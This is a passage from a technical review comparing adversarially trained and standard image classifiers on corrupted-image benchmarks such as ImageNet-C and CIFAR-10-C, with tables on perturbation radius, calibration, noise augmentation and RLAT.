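| Impulse noise | 23.8 → 12.4 | 29.6 → 24.8 | 7.7 → 16.2 |
| Defocus blur | 38.7 → 21.4 | 45.1 → 22.1 | 18.0 → 13.1 |
| Glass blur | 26.8 → 30.8 | 32.8 → 31.7 | 17.4 → 21.6 |
| Motion blur | 38.7 → 30.4 | 48.4 → 30.9 | 21.4 → 19.7 |
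| Zoom blur | 36.2 → 31.4 | 40.5 → 32.0 | 20.2 → 19.2 |
| Snow | 32.5 → 24.4 | 38.7 → 42.0 | 13.3 → 13.8 |
| Frost | 38.1 → 25.6 | 43.9 → 40.4 | 17.3 → 18.3 |
| Fog | 45.8 → 5.8 | 49.1 → 4.6 | 18.1 → 4.3 |
| Brightness | 68.0 → 51.1 | 71.2 → 58.8 | 43.5 → 36.5 |
| Contrast | 39.1 → 7.8 | 42.8 → 9.3 | 14.7 → 4.8 |
| Elastic | 45.2 → 45.4 | 51.1 → 47.2 | 35.4 → 36.8 |
| Pixelate | 44.8 → 53.4 | 50.5 → 54.1 | 28.2 → 42.3 |
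| JPEG | 53.4 → 56.3 | 60.5 → 58.0 | 39.4 → 47.1 |

All three adversarially trained networks classify very few images correctly in fog or at reduced contrast. In fog, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 gets 5.8% of images right, fewer than a standard AlexNet. These two corruptions account for about half of the total accuracy each adversarially trained ResNet loses relative to its standard counterpart. On the other thirteen corruptions, the ResNet-50 trails by 6.2 points on average and the ResNet-152 by 5.4.

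The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results agree more than their averages suggest. All four adversarially trained networks do worse than their standard counterparts on fog, contrast, brightness, defocus blur and motion blur, but better on pixelated images.

The results for noise differ. Averaged over three noise corruptions, the CIFAR-10 network gained 19 points, while the ResNet-152 lost 2 and the ResNet-50 lost 9. One likely reason is that the noise in ImageNet-C is much stronger relative to the usual training radius.

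JPEG compression may also play a part, because Rusak and colleagues tested on the published compressed images, on which most of the benefit of noise training had disappeared in an earlier experiment by Ford and colleagues. But compression does not always have this effect, since a ResNet-50 that Rusak and colleagues trained on noise reached 58% accuracy on the compressed Gaussian noise images, twice that of the standard model.

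### How much of the loss is lost clean accuracy

The adversarially trained ResNet-50 was already 14.7 points behind on clean images (60.5% against 75.2%). That gap is large even for adversarial training, as the average for ImageNet models in Bunzel's survey was 8.5 points. Part of the ten-point loss on ImageNet-C therefore reflects lower overall accuracy rather than sensitivity to corruption.

One way to separate the two effects is to ask what share of its clean accuracy each network keeps:

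- Standard ResNet-50: 39.2 / 75.2 = 52%
- Adversarially trained ResNet-50: 29.1 / 60.5 = 48%

If the adversarially trained network had kept 52% of its clean accuracy, as the standard network did, it would have scored about 31.5% on ImageNet-C. By this estimate, lower clean accuracy explains 7.7 of the 10.1 percentage points between the two networks, and greater sensitivity to corruption the other 2.4. The split is approximate. Elsewhere in the paper, Rusak and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 76.1% for the standard ResNet-50, which would raise the part explained by clean accuracy to about 8 points.

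Fog and contrast more than account for the remaining 2.4 points. Without those two corruptions, the standard network keeps 51% of its clean accuracy and the adversarially trained one keeps 54%. In fog alone, the standard network keeps 61% and the adversarially trained one keeps 10%.

Subtracting corrupted accuracy from clean accuracy gives a different result from dividing one by the other. Accuracy falls by 36.0 points for the standard network and 31.4 for the adversarially trained one, so the adversarially trained network is more robust by this measure. Its advantage is larger in relative mCE, which also uses subtraction. Calculated with the AlexNet error rates that Hendrycks and Dietterich published, relative mCE is about 84 for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 and 105 for the standard one, where lower is better. The adversarially trained network has the worse ordinary mCE, at about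 89 compared with 77.

The standard ResNet-50 is still the better choice for corrupted images because it classifies more of them correctly. But most of the gap came from the adversarially trained network's lower accuracy on all images, so a version of the method that reduced clean accuracy less might do much better on corruptions.

### Handwritten digits

Adversarial training barely lowers accuracy on clean handwritten digits, so lower clean accuracy cannot explain a large drop on corrupted ones. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network classifies 98.5% of clean digits correctly, compared with 99.1% for a standard network of the same design. On the corrupted digits of MNIST-C, Rusak and colleagues found that the adversarially trained network averaged 75.6% accuracy and the standard one 86.9%.

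The network's accuracy fell from 96% to 55% on impulse noise, from 88% to 27% on brightness changes and from 88% to 40% on images with an added stripe. It rose from 72% to 84% on digits reduced to their outlines and from 50% to 63% on fog, so fog does not harm every adversarially trained network.

Ford and colleagues found a similar weakness to noise in Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained digit network. Under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, it classified 78.2% of digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for a standard network. Under pepper noise, which sets randomly chosen pixels to an extreme value, it classified 27.5% correctly and the standard network 81.4%. It did better than the standard network when smooth random distortions shifted the pixels, with 93.2% correct compared with 89.5%.

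Their explanation is that the network had learned a shortcut available only on this dataset. Nearly every pixel in a handwritten digit is close to 0 (black) or 1 (white). A network that rounds each pixel to 0 or 1 therefore removes any change smaller than about 0.5, including all those allowed by the training radius of 0.3.

Larger changes can still turn black pixels white. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 pushes about one black pixel in twenty above 0.5, and the network then treats those pixels as white. Raising the brightness of the whole image could do the same to the entire background. Thresholding pixels in this way would not work on photographs, which contain many intermediate values. The digit results show that a network can satisfy the adversarial training objective without learning anything that helps with larger changes, but they are a poor guide to results on CIFAR-10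 or ImageNet.

Rusak and colleagues compared two more digit networks with standard networks of the same design. The first, trained against ℓ2 attacks, scored 87.0% on MNIST-C, 2.8 points below the standard network's 89.8%. The second, made with a method that puts a provable limit on the damage an attacker can do, scored 68.6%, 5.7 points below its standard counterpart's 74.3%. The smaller gap for the ℓ2-trained network may mean that the type of attack used in training matters, but the networks also differed in other ways.

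### Adversarial logit pairing

Both groups cite a result by Hendrycks and Dietterich as earlier evidence that adversarial training helps on the corruption benchmark. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a publicly available ResNet-50 trained with adversarial logit pairing on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller pictures and 200 classes. Adversarial logit pairing is a variant of adversarial training that also penalises the network for giving different output scores (logits) to an image and its adversarially altered copy.

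The result is for Tiny ImageNet-P, a smaller counterpart of the ImageNet-P stability test, in both the version that Hendrycks and Dietterich posted in December 2018 and the published version of 2019. Rusak and colleagues incorrectly describe the test as one on corrupted images in the style of ImageNet-C. Ford and colleagues cite an even earlier version of the paper.

Compared with the standard model, adversarial logit pairing reduced the average flip probability by 41% and the top-5 distance by 40%. The top-5 distance measures how much the list of the five most likely labels changes. Both metrics measure stability under small changes to the image, so these large improvements don't conflict with the losses in accuracy on ImageNet-C.

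Another experiment in the same paper shows that a network can become more stable without becoming more accurate on corrupted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to give the same output for a clean image and a copy with added noise. This resembles logit pairing, except that the noise is random rather than adversarial. They tried several noise strengths and penalty weights. The best network was slightly more stable on ImageNet-P, with a mean flip rate of 57% instead of 58%, but all the fine-tuned networks had a worse mCE than the original.

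Adversarial logit pairing also complicates a proposal by Ford and colleagues, who suggested using accuracy under noise to catch defences that only appear to work. Some defences merely hide the gradient from the attacker, so PGD finds no damaging change even though many exist. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression and random resizing of the input, and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise.

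Other researchers had also broken adversarial logit pairing, but it made predictions much more stable under small amounts of noise, blur and snow. Greater stability therefore does not prove that a defence resists attacks, though a lack of improvement under noise is a warning sign.

### Five training methods in 2025

More recent adversarial training methods have not removed the dependence on clean accuracy. In *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning*, Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with five methods, all at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. They then tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C without further training.

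The study used ordinary PGD training, three established variants of it, and its own method, Adv-DPNP. Of the variants, TRADES penalises differences between the predictions for clean and altered images, MART puts extra weight on images the network gets wrong, and AT-HE rescales the network's internal features to a fixed length. Adv-DPNP gives each class a reference point among the network's internal features, and only clean images can move that point.

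The table gives accuracy in per cent. The attack column shows accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and the last column shows corruption accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

| Method | Clean | Under attack | CIFAR-10-C | Share of clean accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-DPNP | 84.63 | 49.18 | 76.73 | 91 |
| PGD training | 83.78 | 48.20 | 76.16 | 91 |
| TRADES | 81.38 | 49.00 | 73.84 | 91 |
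| AT-HE | 80.28 | 47.29 | 73.20 | 91 |
| MART | 79.60 | 48.18 | 69.04 | 87 |

The five networks rank in the same order on CIFAR-10-C as on clean images. Four of them keep 91% of their clean accuracy on corrupted images, so the differences among those four almost entirely reflect clean accuracy. Resistance to attack is a weaker predictor of accuracy on corruptions. TRADES withstands AutoAttack slightly better than PGD training but is more than two points worse on corruptions. Five networks are too few to establish a rule, and the differences under attack are small.

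Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues report no CIFAR-10-C result for a standard ResNet-18, so their test cannot show whether any of the five methods beats ordinary training. Their standard network reached 94.39% accuracy on clean images and would need to keep about 81% of that accuracy on corrupted images to match Adv-DPNP. Ford and colleagues' standard network kept about 80%. The two studies used different networks and averaged over different sets of corruptions, but the comparison suggests that adversarial training's lead on CIFAR-10-C could be much smaller for a ResNet-18 than the almost five points found in 2019.

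### A radius chosen for another purpose

Rusak and colleagues concluded that standard adversarial training in general does not increase robustness to common corruptions. That is broader than their evidence, because each network they tested had trained with a single radius, which its makers chose for resisting attacks rather than for accuracy in fog or noise. The same is true of the CIFAR-10 network, whose radius of 8/255 is a convention in research on attacks.

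A different radius could improve or worsen the result. A smaller radius usually lowers clean accuracy by less, and lost clean accuracy caused most of the ResNet-50's deficit. But a smaller radius also trains the network on weaker changes, which might reduce the gains on noise and pixelation. Testing one finished network cannot establish which radius balances these effects best, or whether any radius would let the network beat the standard model on ImageNet-C.

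Such tests also cannot isolate the effect of adversarial training. The adversarially trained ResNet-152 had a denoising layer that its standard counterpart lacked, and networks from different groups can also differ in training time, augmentation and other settings. A fair comparison requires training the same network several times with only the radius changed, including once with a radius of zero. Researchers who did this found that small radii can give much better results on corruptions than the usual radii.

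## Experiments that vary the size and type of the training perturbation

Kireev and colleagues trained the same network many times, each with a different perturbation radius. On CIFAR-10-C, a small radius raised accuracy by about eight points over standard training, while the usual radius of 8/255 slightly lowered it. On a subset of ImageNet, even the best radius raised accuracy by less than one point.

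### The best radius on each dataset

Kireev and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, they tried seven ℓ∞ radii from 0.1/255 to 16/255 and eight ℓ2 radii from 0.01 to 1. They used a one-step attack at small radii, where it works as well as PGD, and ten PGD steps at 8/255. Apart from the attack, they altered the training images only by mirroring and cropping.

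The search used ImageNet-100, which keeps every tenth ImageNet class, because searching on the full dataset would have required too much compute. The table gives accuracy in per cent at the best radius for each perturbation type.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 47.5 |
| ℓ∞ | 93.3 | 82.7 | 86.5 | 47.7 |
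| ℓ2 | 93.6 | 83.4 | 86.3 | 48.4 |

The best ℓ∞ radius on CIFAR-10 was 1/255, which lets the attacker change each colour value by at most one step. At 8/255, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 73.8%, nearly nine points lower than at 1/255 and just below the accuracy of standard training. The best ℓ2 radius was 0.1, a fifth of the usual 0.5.

The ℓ2-trained network's lead over the standard one on CIFAR-10-C grows with corruption severity, from 3.5 points at severity 1 to 13.9 at severity 5. Results were similar with a larger network, a Wide ResNet (WRN-28-10), which reached 75.6% accuracy with standard training, 84.8% with ℓ∞ training and 85.5% with ℓ2 training.

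### Why a small radius works better

Kireev and colleagues explain the result as a balance between more stable predictions and lower clean accuracy. Going from standard training to a radius of 1/255 lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points but shrank the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy from 20.5 points to 10.6.

In *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at each ℓ∞ radius from 1/255 to 12/255. They averaged their results over 19 corruptions, the usual 15 and the four extra ones.

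| Radius | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 92.25 | 81.80 | 10.45 |
| 2/255 | 91.79 | 81.97 | 9.82 |
| 4/255 | 89.09 | 80.19 | 8.90 |
| 8/255 | 83.63 | 75.46 | 8.17 |
| 12/255 | 76.50 | 69.37 | 7.13 |

The gap keeps shrinking, so the networks do become more stable, but clean accuracy falls much faster. Between 1/255 and 8/255, the gap narrows by 2.3 points and clean accuracy drops by 8.6. (The paper lists two sets of clean accuracies. The other set puts the 1/255 network at 88.25%, which is hard to reconcile with its 90.62% on images with altered brightness.)

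The best radius for resisting attacks is larger. Of these networks, the one trained at 8/255 did best against attacks of 4/255, so a radius chosen for security will usually be too large for the best accuracy on corrupted images.

Sridhar and colleagues suggest that the difference in accuracy has a cause inside the network, where many units switch on or off depending on whether their input is above zero. In networks trained at small radii, the average input to the last of these units was further from zero, so a corruption should be less likely to flip them. They observed this pattern across radii but did not test whether it causes the difference.

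### Different corruptions need different radii

The radius that works best on average is a compromise, because adversarial training helps with some corruptions and hurts with others. The table shows some of the ℓ2 results of Kireev and colleagues on CIFAR-10-C, in per cent. A radius of 0 means standard training.

| Corruption | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 59.6 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
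| Impulse noise | 51.5 | 58.7 | 75.1 | 79.7 | 75.0 |
| Glass blur | 56.6 | 62.7 | 77.2 | 81.5 | 76.7 |
| JPEG | 79.3 | 86.0 | 90.2 | 86.7 | 81.5 |
| Frost | 80.6 | 84.4 | 86.9 | 79.7 | 71.5 |
| Brightness | 93.3 | 93.2 | 92.0 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 86.7 | 77.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 72.3 | 63.5 | 50.5 | 44.0 |
| Average of all 15 | 74.6 | 78.2 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 73.7 |

The best training radius is 0.5 for impulse noise and about 0.05 for frost. No radius beats standard training on fog, contrast or brightness, and even a radius of 0.01 lowers accuracy on contrast by four points. At 0.1, the best radius on average, accuracy rises on the other twelve corruptions but falls by 11 points on fog and 13 on contrast. Tuning the radius therefore reduces the weakness that Ford and colleagues found at 8/255 but does not remove it.

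In Kireev and colleagues' figures, ℓ2 training does not improve average accuracy on weather corruptions, although they also state that it helps with each of the four groups of corruptions. Averaged over snow, frost, fog and brightness, the standard network reaches 86.3% and the ℓ2-trained one 85.8%.

One variant of adversarial training, AdvProp, did keep its accuracy in fog. It trains on both clean and adversarial images, with separate normalisation layers for each kind (these layers rescale the network's internal values), and uses only the clean-image layers at test time. In tests by Kireev and colleagues, AdvProp reached 88.2% in fog, almost the same as standard training, and 68.6% on contrast. Its average of 82.9% was close to that of ordinary ℓ∞ training because it did worse on noise than the ℓ2-trained network. Mixing clean and adversarial images without the separate layers brought no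 benefit.

### The small gain on ImageNet-100

Kireev and colleagues write in their abstract that adversarial training with a well-chosen radius can be "a strong baseline" against common corruptions. On ImageNet-100-C, its accuracy is higher than that of standard training by 0.2 points with ℓ∞ perturbations and 0.9 points with ℓ2 perturbations. The 0.9-point gain is uncertain because the ℓ2 network's average accuracy is given as 48.4%, but its accuracies at the five severities average 48.2%. The 0.2-point gain could easily be chance, since the researchers repeated training with different random starting points only for another method on CIFAR-10, where the standard deviation was also 0.2 points.

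The averages hide a difference between mild and severe corruptions.

| Severity | Standard | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.9 | 70.6 | 70.1 |
| 2 | 58.7 | 57.9 | 58.3 |
| 3 | 47.3 | 46.5 | 47.8 |
| 4 | 35.2 | 36.2 | 37.0 |
| 5 | 25.4 | 27.4 | 27.9 |

Both adversarially trained networks are slightly worse than the standard one at severities 1 and 2 and better at 4 and 5. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) found a similar pattern on the full ImageNet-C, where the accuracy of adversarially trained models levelled off at high severities. It attributes this to adversarially trained networks relying more on shape, since severe corruption destroys texture. The ImageNet-100 results give no reason to prefer adversarial training for images that are only mildly degraded.

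The corruptions in ImageNet-C are also much further from the training perturbations than those on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ2 norm of Gaussian noise is roughly 22 to 55 times the best ℓ2 training radius. ImageNet photographs have 150,528 colour values, so even the mildest noise in ImageNet-C has a norm of about 31. This is at least 300 times the best ℓ2 radius on ImageNet-100, which was no more than 0.1. Kireev and colleagues also tested on the published JPEG files, which may have hidden some of the gain on noise.

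### Calibration

A classifier usually outputs a confidence with each label. If it is well calibrated, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. Good calibration matters for corrupted images because it lets a system take no action, or request human review, when confidence is low.

Kireev and colleagues measured this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sorted predictions into 15 bins by confidence, took the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the differences, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. A network that is always 90% confident and right 75% of the time has an ECE of 15%.

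They also tried temperature rescaling, a common fix that divides the network's output scores by a single number before converting them to confidences. They chose that number using clean test images. The table gives the ECE on corrupted images, in per cent, before and after rescaling; lower is better.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C, rescaled | ImageNet-100-C | ImageNet-100-C, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
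| Standard | 16.6 | 11.3 | 10.0 | 6.4 |
| ℓ∞ | 10.8 | 6.5 | 12.4 | 10.9 |
| ℓ2 | 10.5 | 5.8 | 9.4 | 6.5 |

On CIFAR-10-C, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 adversarial training both cut calibration error by more than a third, and the advantage remains after rescaling. On ImageNet-100-C, ℓ2 training improves calibration slightly, but the benefit disappears after rescaling. ℓ∞ training makes calibration worse there, although a table caption in the paper says that both kinds of training substantially improve it.

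Calibration cannot replace accuracy as a measure. On CIFAR-10-C, the expected calibration error (ECE) tended to fall as the perturbation radius grew, even at radii where accuracy also fell. A network that assigned every class the same probability would be perfectly calibrated but no more accurate than chance. On clean CIFAR-10 images, adversarial training raised the ECE slightly, from 2.9% to 3.7% for ℓ2 and 3.9% for ℓ∞.

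### Worst-case changes and random noise

Adversarial training at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1 changes the training images only slightly, yet the resulting network is much more accurate than a standard one on corruptions dozens of times larger. Kireev and colleagues asked why this works better than adding noise of realistic size to every training image. Their explanation depends on where the training images lie.

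On a CIFAR-10 image, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.05 has a length (σ√n) of about 2.77, and almost every sample falls within 0.11 of that value. The noisy copies of a photograph therefore lie in a thin shell around it. The two training methods minimise different quantities:

- Noise training: the average of L(θ, x + δ) over changes δ with length of about σ√n
- Adversarial training: the maximum of L(θ, x + δ) over all changes δ with length at most ε

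If the maximum loss over a ball around a clean photograph is small, the loss is small everywhere in the ball, including on the photograph itself. A small average loss over the shell of noisy images around the photograph doesn't guarantee a small loss inside the shell. A network trained only on images with one level of noise may therefore do well at that level and worse on cleaner images.

Kireev and colleagues took 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, added noise at levels from 0 to 0.1, and measured the loss. For a network trained with noise of σ = 0.05 on every image, the loss was lowest just below 0.05 and rose in both directions. They call this σ-overfitting, since the network has fitted the strength of the noise as well as its type. The adversarially trained network did not show this overfitting.

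Leaving half of each training batch clean largely solved the problem on CIFAR-10, because the network then trained on both the clean images and the shell of perturbed images around them.

| Gaussian noise added to | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every training image | 92.5 | 80.5 | 86.4 | 46.7 |
| Half of them | 93.2 | 85.0 | 83.8 | 55.2 |

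The two versions also used different noise strengths because Kireev and colleagues tuned each separately. On CIFAR-10, the best σ was 0.05 for noise on every image and 0.1 for noise on half. On ImageNet-100, noise on every image did so much harm that the best σ was 0.001, the smallest value they tried, and even that did worse than standard training. Noise on half the images worked far better there but did not completely remove the overfitting. The loss peaked at a noise level of 0.2, where it was about 1.6 times as high as at 0.45.

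Results for "Gaussian noise augmentation" therefore depend on the recipe. Ford and colleagues drew a new σ for each image, between zero and a maximum, and Kireev and colleagues place this recipe between their own two versions. Their version that added noise to half the images also beat tuned ℓ2 training on both datasets, although it had trained on one of the test corruptions.

A simpler explanation for the success of small radii is that they merely flatten the loss around each image. For a very small change δ, the loss is approximately L(x) + δ·∇L(x). The worst δ of length ε points along the gradient, which gives

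L(x) + ε‖∇L(x)‖₂

Adversarial training with a tiny radius should act like a penalty on the length of the gradient. Kireev and colleagues trained a network with that penalty directly and tuned the penalty's strength. The network reached about 78% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, but improved on standard training by less than half as much as ℓ2 adversarial training did. So even at a radius of 0.1, the worst-case search apparently finds changes that the gradient at the clean image does not predict.

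### Training against perceptual changes

ℓ2 training did better than ℓ∞ training on both datasets, so the way researchers measure the size of a change matters too. Kireev and colleagues next tried a measure closer to human perception. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares two images by the activations they produce inside a neural network, meaning the values its layers compute:

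d(x, x′)² = Σₗ αₗ ‖φₗ(x) − φₗ(x′)‖₂²

Here φₗ(x) is the activations in layer l, and the weights αₗ come from human judgements of which images look alike. On CIFAR-10-C, LPIPS distance tracks the damage from most corruptions better than ℓ2 distance does. For example, fog at its strongest setting does more harm than the strongest brightness change. Its LPIPS distance from the original is also larger (0.33 against 0.13), but its ℓ2 distance is not. For noise, however, ℓ2 fits the errors better than LPIPS.

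Training against the worst change within an LPIPS limit takes a lot of computation. After each step of PGD, the algorithm must bring the image back within the limit, and there is no formula for doing this because LPIPS distance depends on a neural network. Kireev and colleagues avoided the problem by attacking the activations instead of the image.

Suppose that the distance uses only one layer. The network can then be split into φ, which turns the image into activations, and h, which turns the activations into a prediction. The attacker's problem is

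maximise over δ: L(h(φ(x + δ))), subject to ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖₂ ≤ ε

Now introduce a slack variable s, equal to the change in the activations: s = φ(x + δ) − φ(x). The problem becomes

maximise over δ and s: L(h(φ(x) + s)), subject to ‖s‖₂ ≤ ε and s = φ(x + δ) − φ(x)

The second constraint requires that some real change to the image produces s. It is the only part that still involves δ, and it is what makes the problem hard. Dropping it leaves

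maximise over s: L(h(φ(x) + s)), subject to ‖s‖₂ ≤ ε

This is an ordinary ℓ2 attack on the activations, and keeping s within the limit only requires scaling it down. Every s that was allowed before is still allowed, so the new maximum is at least as high as the old one. The attack can now also use values of s that no image could produce, and training may go partly toward resisting them.

When training perturbs several layers, each layer has its own perturbation and size limit. The full method, relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT), perturbs the input, the output of the first convolution and the outputs of the later blocks. It computes the gradient at each of these points, moves each set of activations along its gradient by the full limit, and then updates the network's weights.

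RLAT is less closely tied to human perception than its name suggests. It uses the activations of the network being trained, which change constantly, so the weights learned from human judgements no longer apply. Kireev and colleagues set the limits with a simple rule based on each layer's size and depth, which they chose because it worked better than the alternatives they tried. Still, RLAT made networks more resistant to LPIPS attacks on real images than either ℓ2 training or Fast PAT, an earlier perceptual method by Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi.

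RLAT reached 84.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, 0.7 points above ℓ2 training, and 48.8% on ImageNet-100-C, 0.4 points above. Its expected calibration error was also slightly lower than that of ℓ2 training on both. But it was a little less accurate on the fog and contrast corruptions, at 76.7% and 62.6% on CIFAR-10-C. RLAT took 1.8 hours to train on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.8 for standard training, 1.3 for ℓ2 or ℓ∞ training and 9.4 for Fast PAT.

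The paper reports Fast PAT's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C as 80.6% in one table and 82.4% in another. On ImageNet-100, Fast PAT averaged only 45.2% on corrupted images, but its 29.1% at severity 5 was the best result among the methods without extra augmentation. That comparison somewhat favours Fast PAT, because it used the larger ResNet-50.

### Combining RLAT with data augmentation

RLAT is most useful when combined with other methods. The table shows percentage accuracy on corrupted images without and with RLAT. AugMix blends several randomly altered copies of a photograph, and an optional consistency penalty discourages the classifier from making different predictions for those copies. DeepAugment distorts images with an image-processing network, Stylized ImageNet repaints them in the style of artworks, and ANT adds learned noise.

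| Augmentation | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6 → 84.1 | 47.5 → 48.8 |
| DeepAugment | 85.3 → 87.8 | not tested |
| AugMix | 86.6 → 88.5 | 52.3 → 54.8 |
| AugMix with consistency penalty | 88.6 → 89.6 | 59.3 → 61.1 |
| Stylized ImageNet | not tested | 53.7 → 54.3 |
| ANT | not tested | 57.7 → 58.3 |

RLAT improves every combination, so adversarial training must teach the network something that these augmentations do not. On ImageNet-100-C, RLAT adds more to AugMix than to standard training, but AugMix with its consistency penalty still scores ten points higher than RLAT alone.

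Ordinary ℓ2 adversarial training provides most of the benefit without the perceptual distance that RLAT uses. With plain AugMix, it reaches 88.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 88.5% for RLAT. Adding the consistency penalty raises these figures to 89.0% and 89.6%.

RLAT's gains carry over only weakly to other kinds of unfamiliar images. Without data augmentation, it raised accuracy by 0.4 points on unusual natural photographs and 1.1 points on stylised photographs, and lowered it by 0.1 points on paintings, toys and other renditions.

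### Choosing the radius on the test corruptions

Kireev and colleagues chose each radius by its accuracy on the same 15 corruptions they used to report results. Other studies do this too, but it can inflate results, and the gain on ImageNet-100 was less than one point, small enough for such inflation to matter.

They checked for overfitting by choosing the radius again using only the four extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich set aside for tuning. Across ℓ∞, ℓ2 and RLAT training on both datasets, this gave the same radius in five of the six cases. The exception was ℓ∞ training on ImageNet-100, where the new radius gave the same test accuracy. With so few radii to choose from, there was little opportunity to overfit.

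The check does not show that the same radius would suit other kinds of degradation, because the four extra corruptions come from the same four groups as those in the test set. Speckle noise, for example, resembles Gaussian noise. The results for individual corruptions suggest that the best radius depends heavily on which corruptions are included. For a benchmark made only of fog, contrast and brightness, the best radius would have been zero.

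Sridhar and colleagues independently tested the effect of the radius. Their best ResNet-18 used a radius of 2/255, and the one using 1/255 scored only 0.2 points lower. Their best Wide ResNet scored 84.0%, also with 2/255, the smallest radius they tried for that model.

### Why two studies disagree about 8/255

At a perturbation radius of 8/255, the ResNet-18 that Kireev and colleagues trained was slightly worse than its standard counterpart, but the network that Ford and colleagues tested was almost five points better than its standard counterpart. Kireev and colleagues attribute the difference to network architecture and training settings.

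The two studies disagree mainly about the adversarially trained networks, because their standard models have similar averages on the 13 corruptions that both used: 76.3% for Kireev and colleagues and 77.4% for Ford and colleagues.

Network size does not seem to be the main cause either. Sridhar and colleagues trained both architectures at 8/255, and their Wide ResNet averages 75.6% on the usual 15 corruptions, only about one point more than their ResNet-18. On the 13 shared corruptions, the Wide ResNet is still more than five points behind the network in the 2019 test.

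Two thirds of that shortfall comes from fog and contrast. The network in the 2019 test scored 72.7% on fog and 77.0% on contrast, while the Wide ResNet of Sridhar and colleagues scored 59.1% and 42.0%. Preprocessing could explain the difference, because a uniform loss of contrast hardly affects a network that first rescales every image to the same average and spread of colour values. The standard models' results are consistent with this explanation, since the standard model in the 2019 test scored 92.2% on contrast and the one tested by Kireev and colleagues scored only 76.4%.

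Sridhar and colleagues report much larger leads over standard training at 8/255, of 9 points for the ResNet-18 and 18 for the Wide ResNet, but their standard networks were weak. Those networks had trained for a quarter as many epochs (passes through the data) as the adversarial ones, and their clean accuracies were about 85.5%, roughly ten points below normal. Compared with the stronger standard ResNet-18 of Kireev and colleagues, Sridhar and colleagues' 8/255 ResNet-18 is almost exactly level, at 74.5% on the usual 15 corruptions. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-C, 8/255 is therefore about the radius at which adversarial training stops helping.

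### Full ImageNet and vision transformers

Among adversarially trained networks, small radii also do best on the full ImageNet. Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, tested four publicly released ResNet-50s trained with ℓ2 radii of 0.1, 1, 3 and 5. The network trained at 0.1 had the highest clean accuracy and lost the smallest share of it on ImageNet-C. Lower clean accuracy therefore cannot fully explain why the larger radii did worse. This comparison does not show whether a radius of 0.1 beats standard training.

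When Yamada and Otani retrained the same networks to find objects in a picture or label its regions, the order reversed, and the network that started from a radius of 0.1 lost the largest share of its performance under corruption. A radius that works well for classification may therefore not suit other tasks.

*How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?* (2024) lists the clean accuracy of more networks from this series.

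| ℓ2 radius | Clean ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 75.67 |
| 0.1 | 74.79 |
| 0.5 | 73.17 |
| 1 | 70.42 |
| 3 | 62.83 |
| 5 | 56.14 |

A standard ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of about 76%, so training with a radius of 0.1 lowers accuracy by little more than one point, and a radius of 5 lowers it by about twenty. Rusak and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50, which lost ten points on ImageNet-C, had a clean accuracy of 60.5%, similar to the networks at the bottom of this table. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) tested 48 ResNet-50s, including some adversarially trained with a range of radii. Across all 48, resistance to PGD did not correlate with most of their other tests of generalisation.

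Changing the type of perturbation can help more, especially for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process the relations between them. *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training* (2022) describes a method that encodes each image using a fixed vocabulary of visual elements and trains on adversarial changes to that code. On the full ImageNet-C, the method raised accuracy from 39.2% to 41.1% for a ResNet-50 and from 57.2% to 65.2% for a vision transformer.

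The ResNet-50 still lost accuracy on fog and contrast, but the transformer improved on all 15 corruptions, including fog (from 61.6% to 69.6%) and contrast (from 60.2% to 71.7%). Adversarial training therefore does not always reduce accuracy in fog, though this comparison cannot separate the effects of the transformer's design and its original training.

Pyramid adversarial training, also used for vision transformers, perturbs training images at several scales, from single pixels to large blocks. *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (2023) reports that sharing perturbation patterns across images, instead of making a new one for each image, improves accuracy on both clean and unfamiliar images. This version gains about as much clean accuracy as the original method and trains up to 70% faster.

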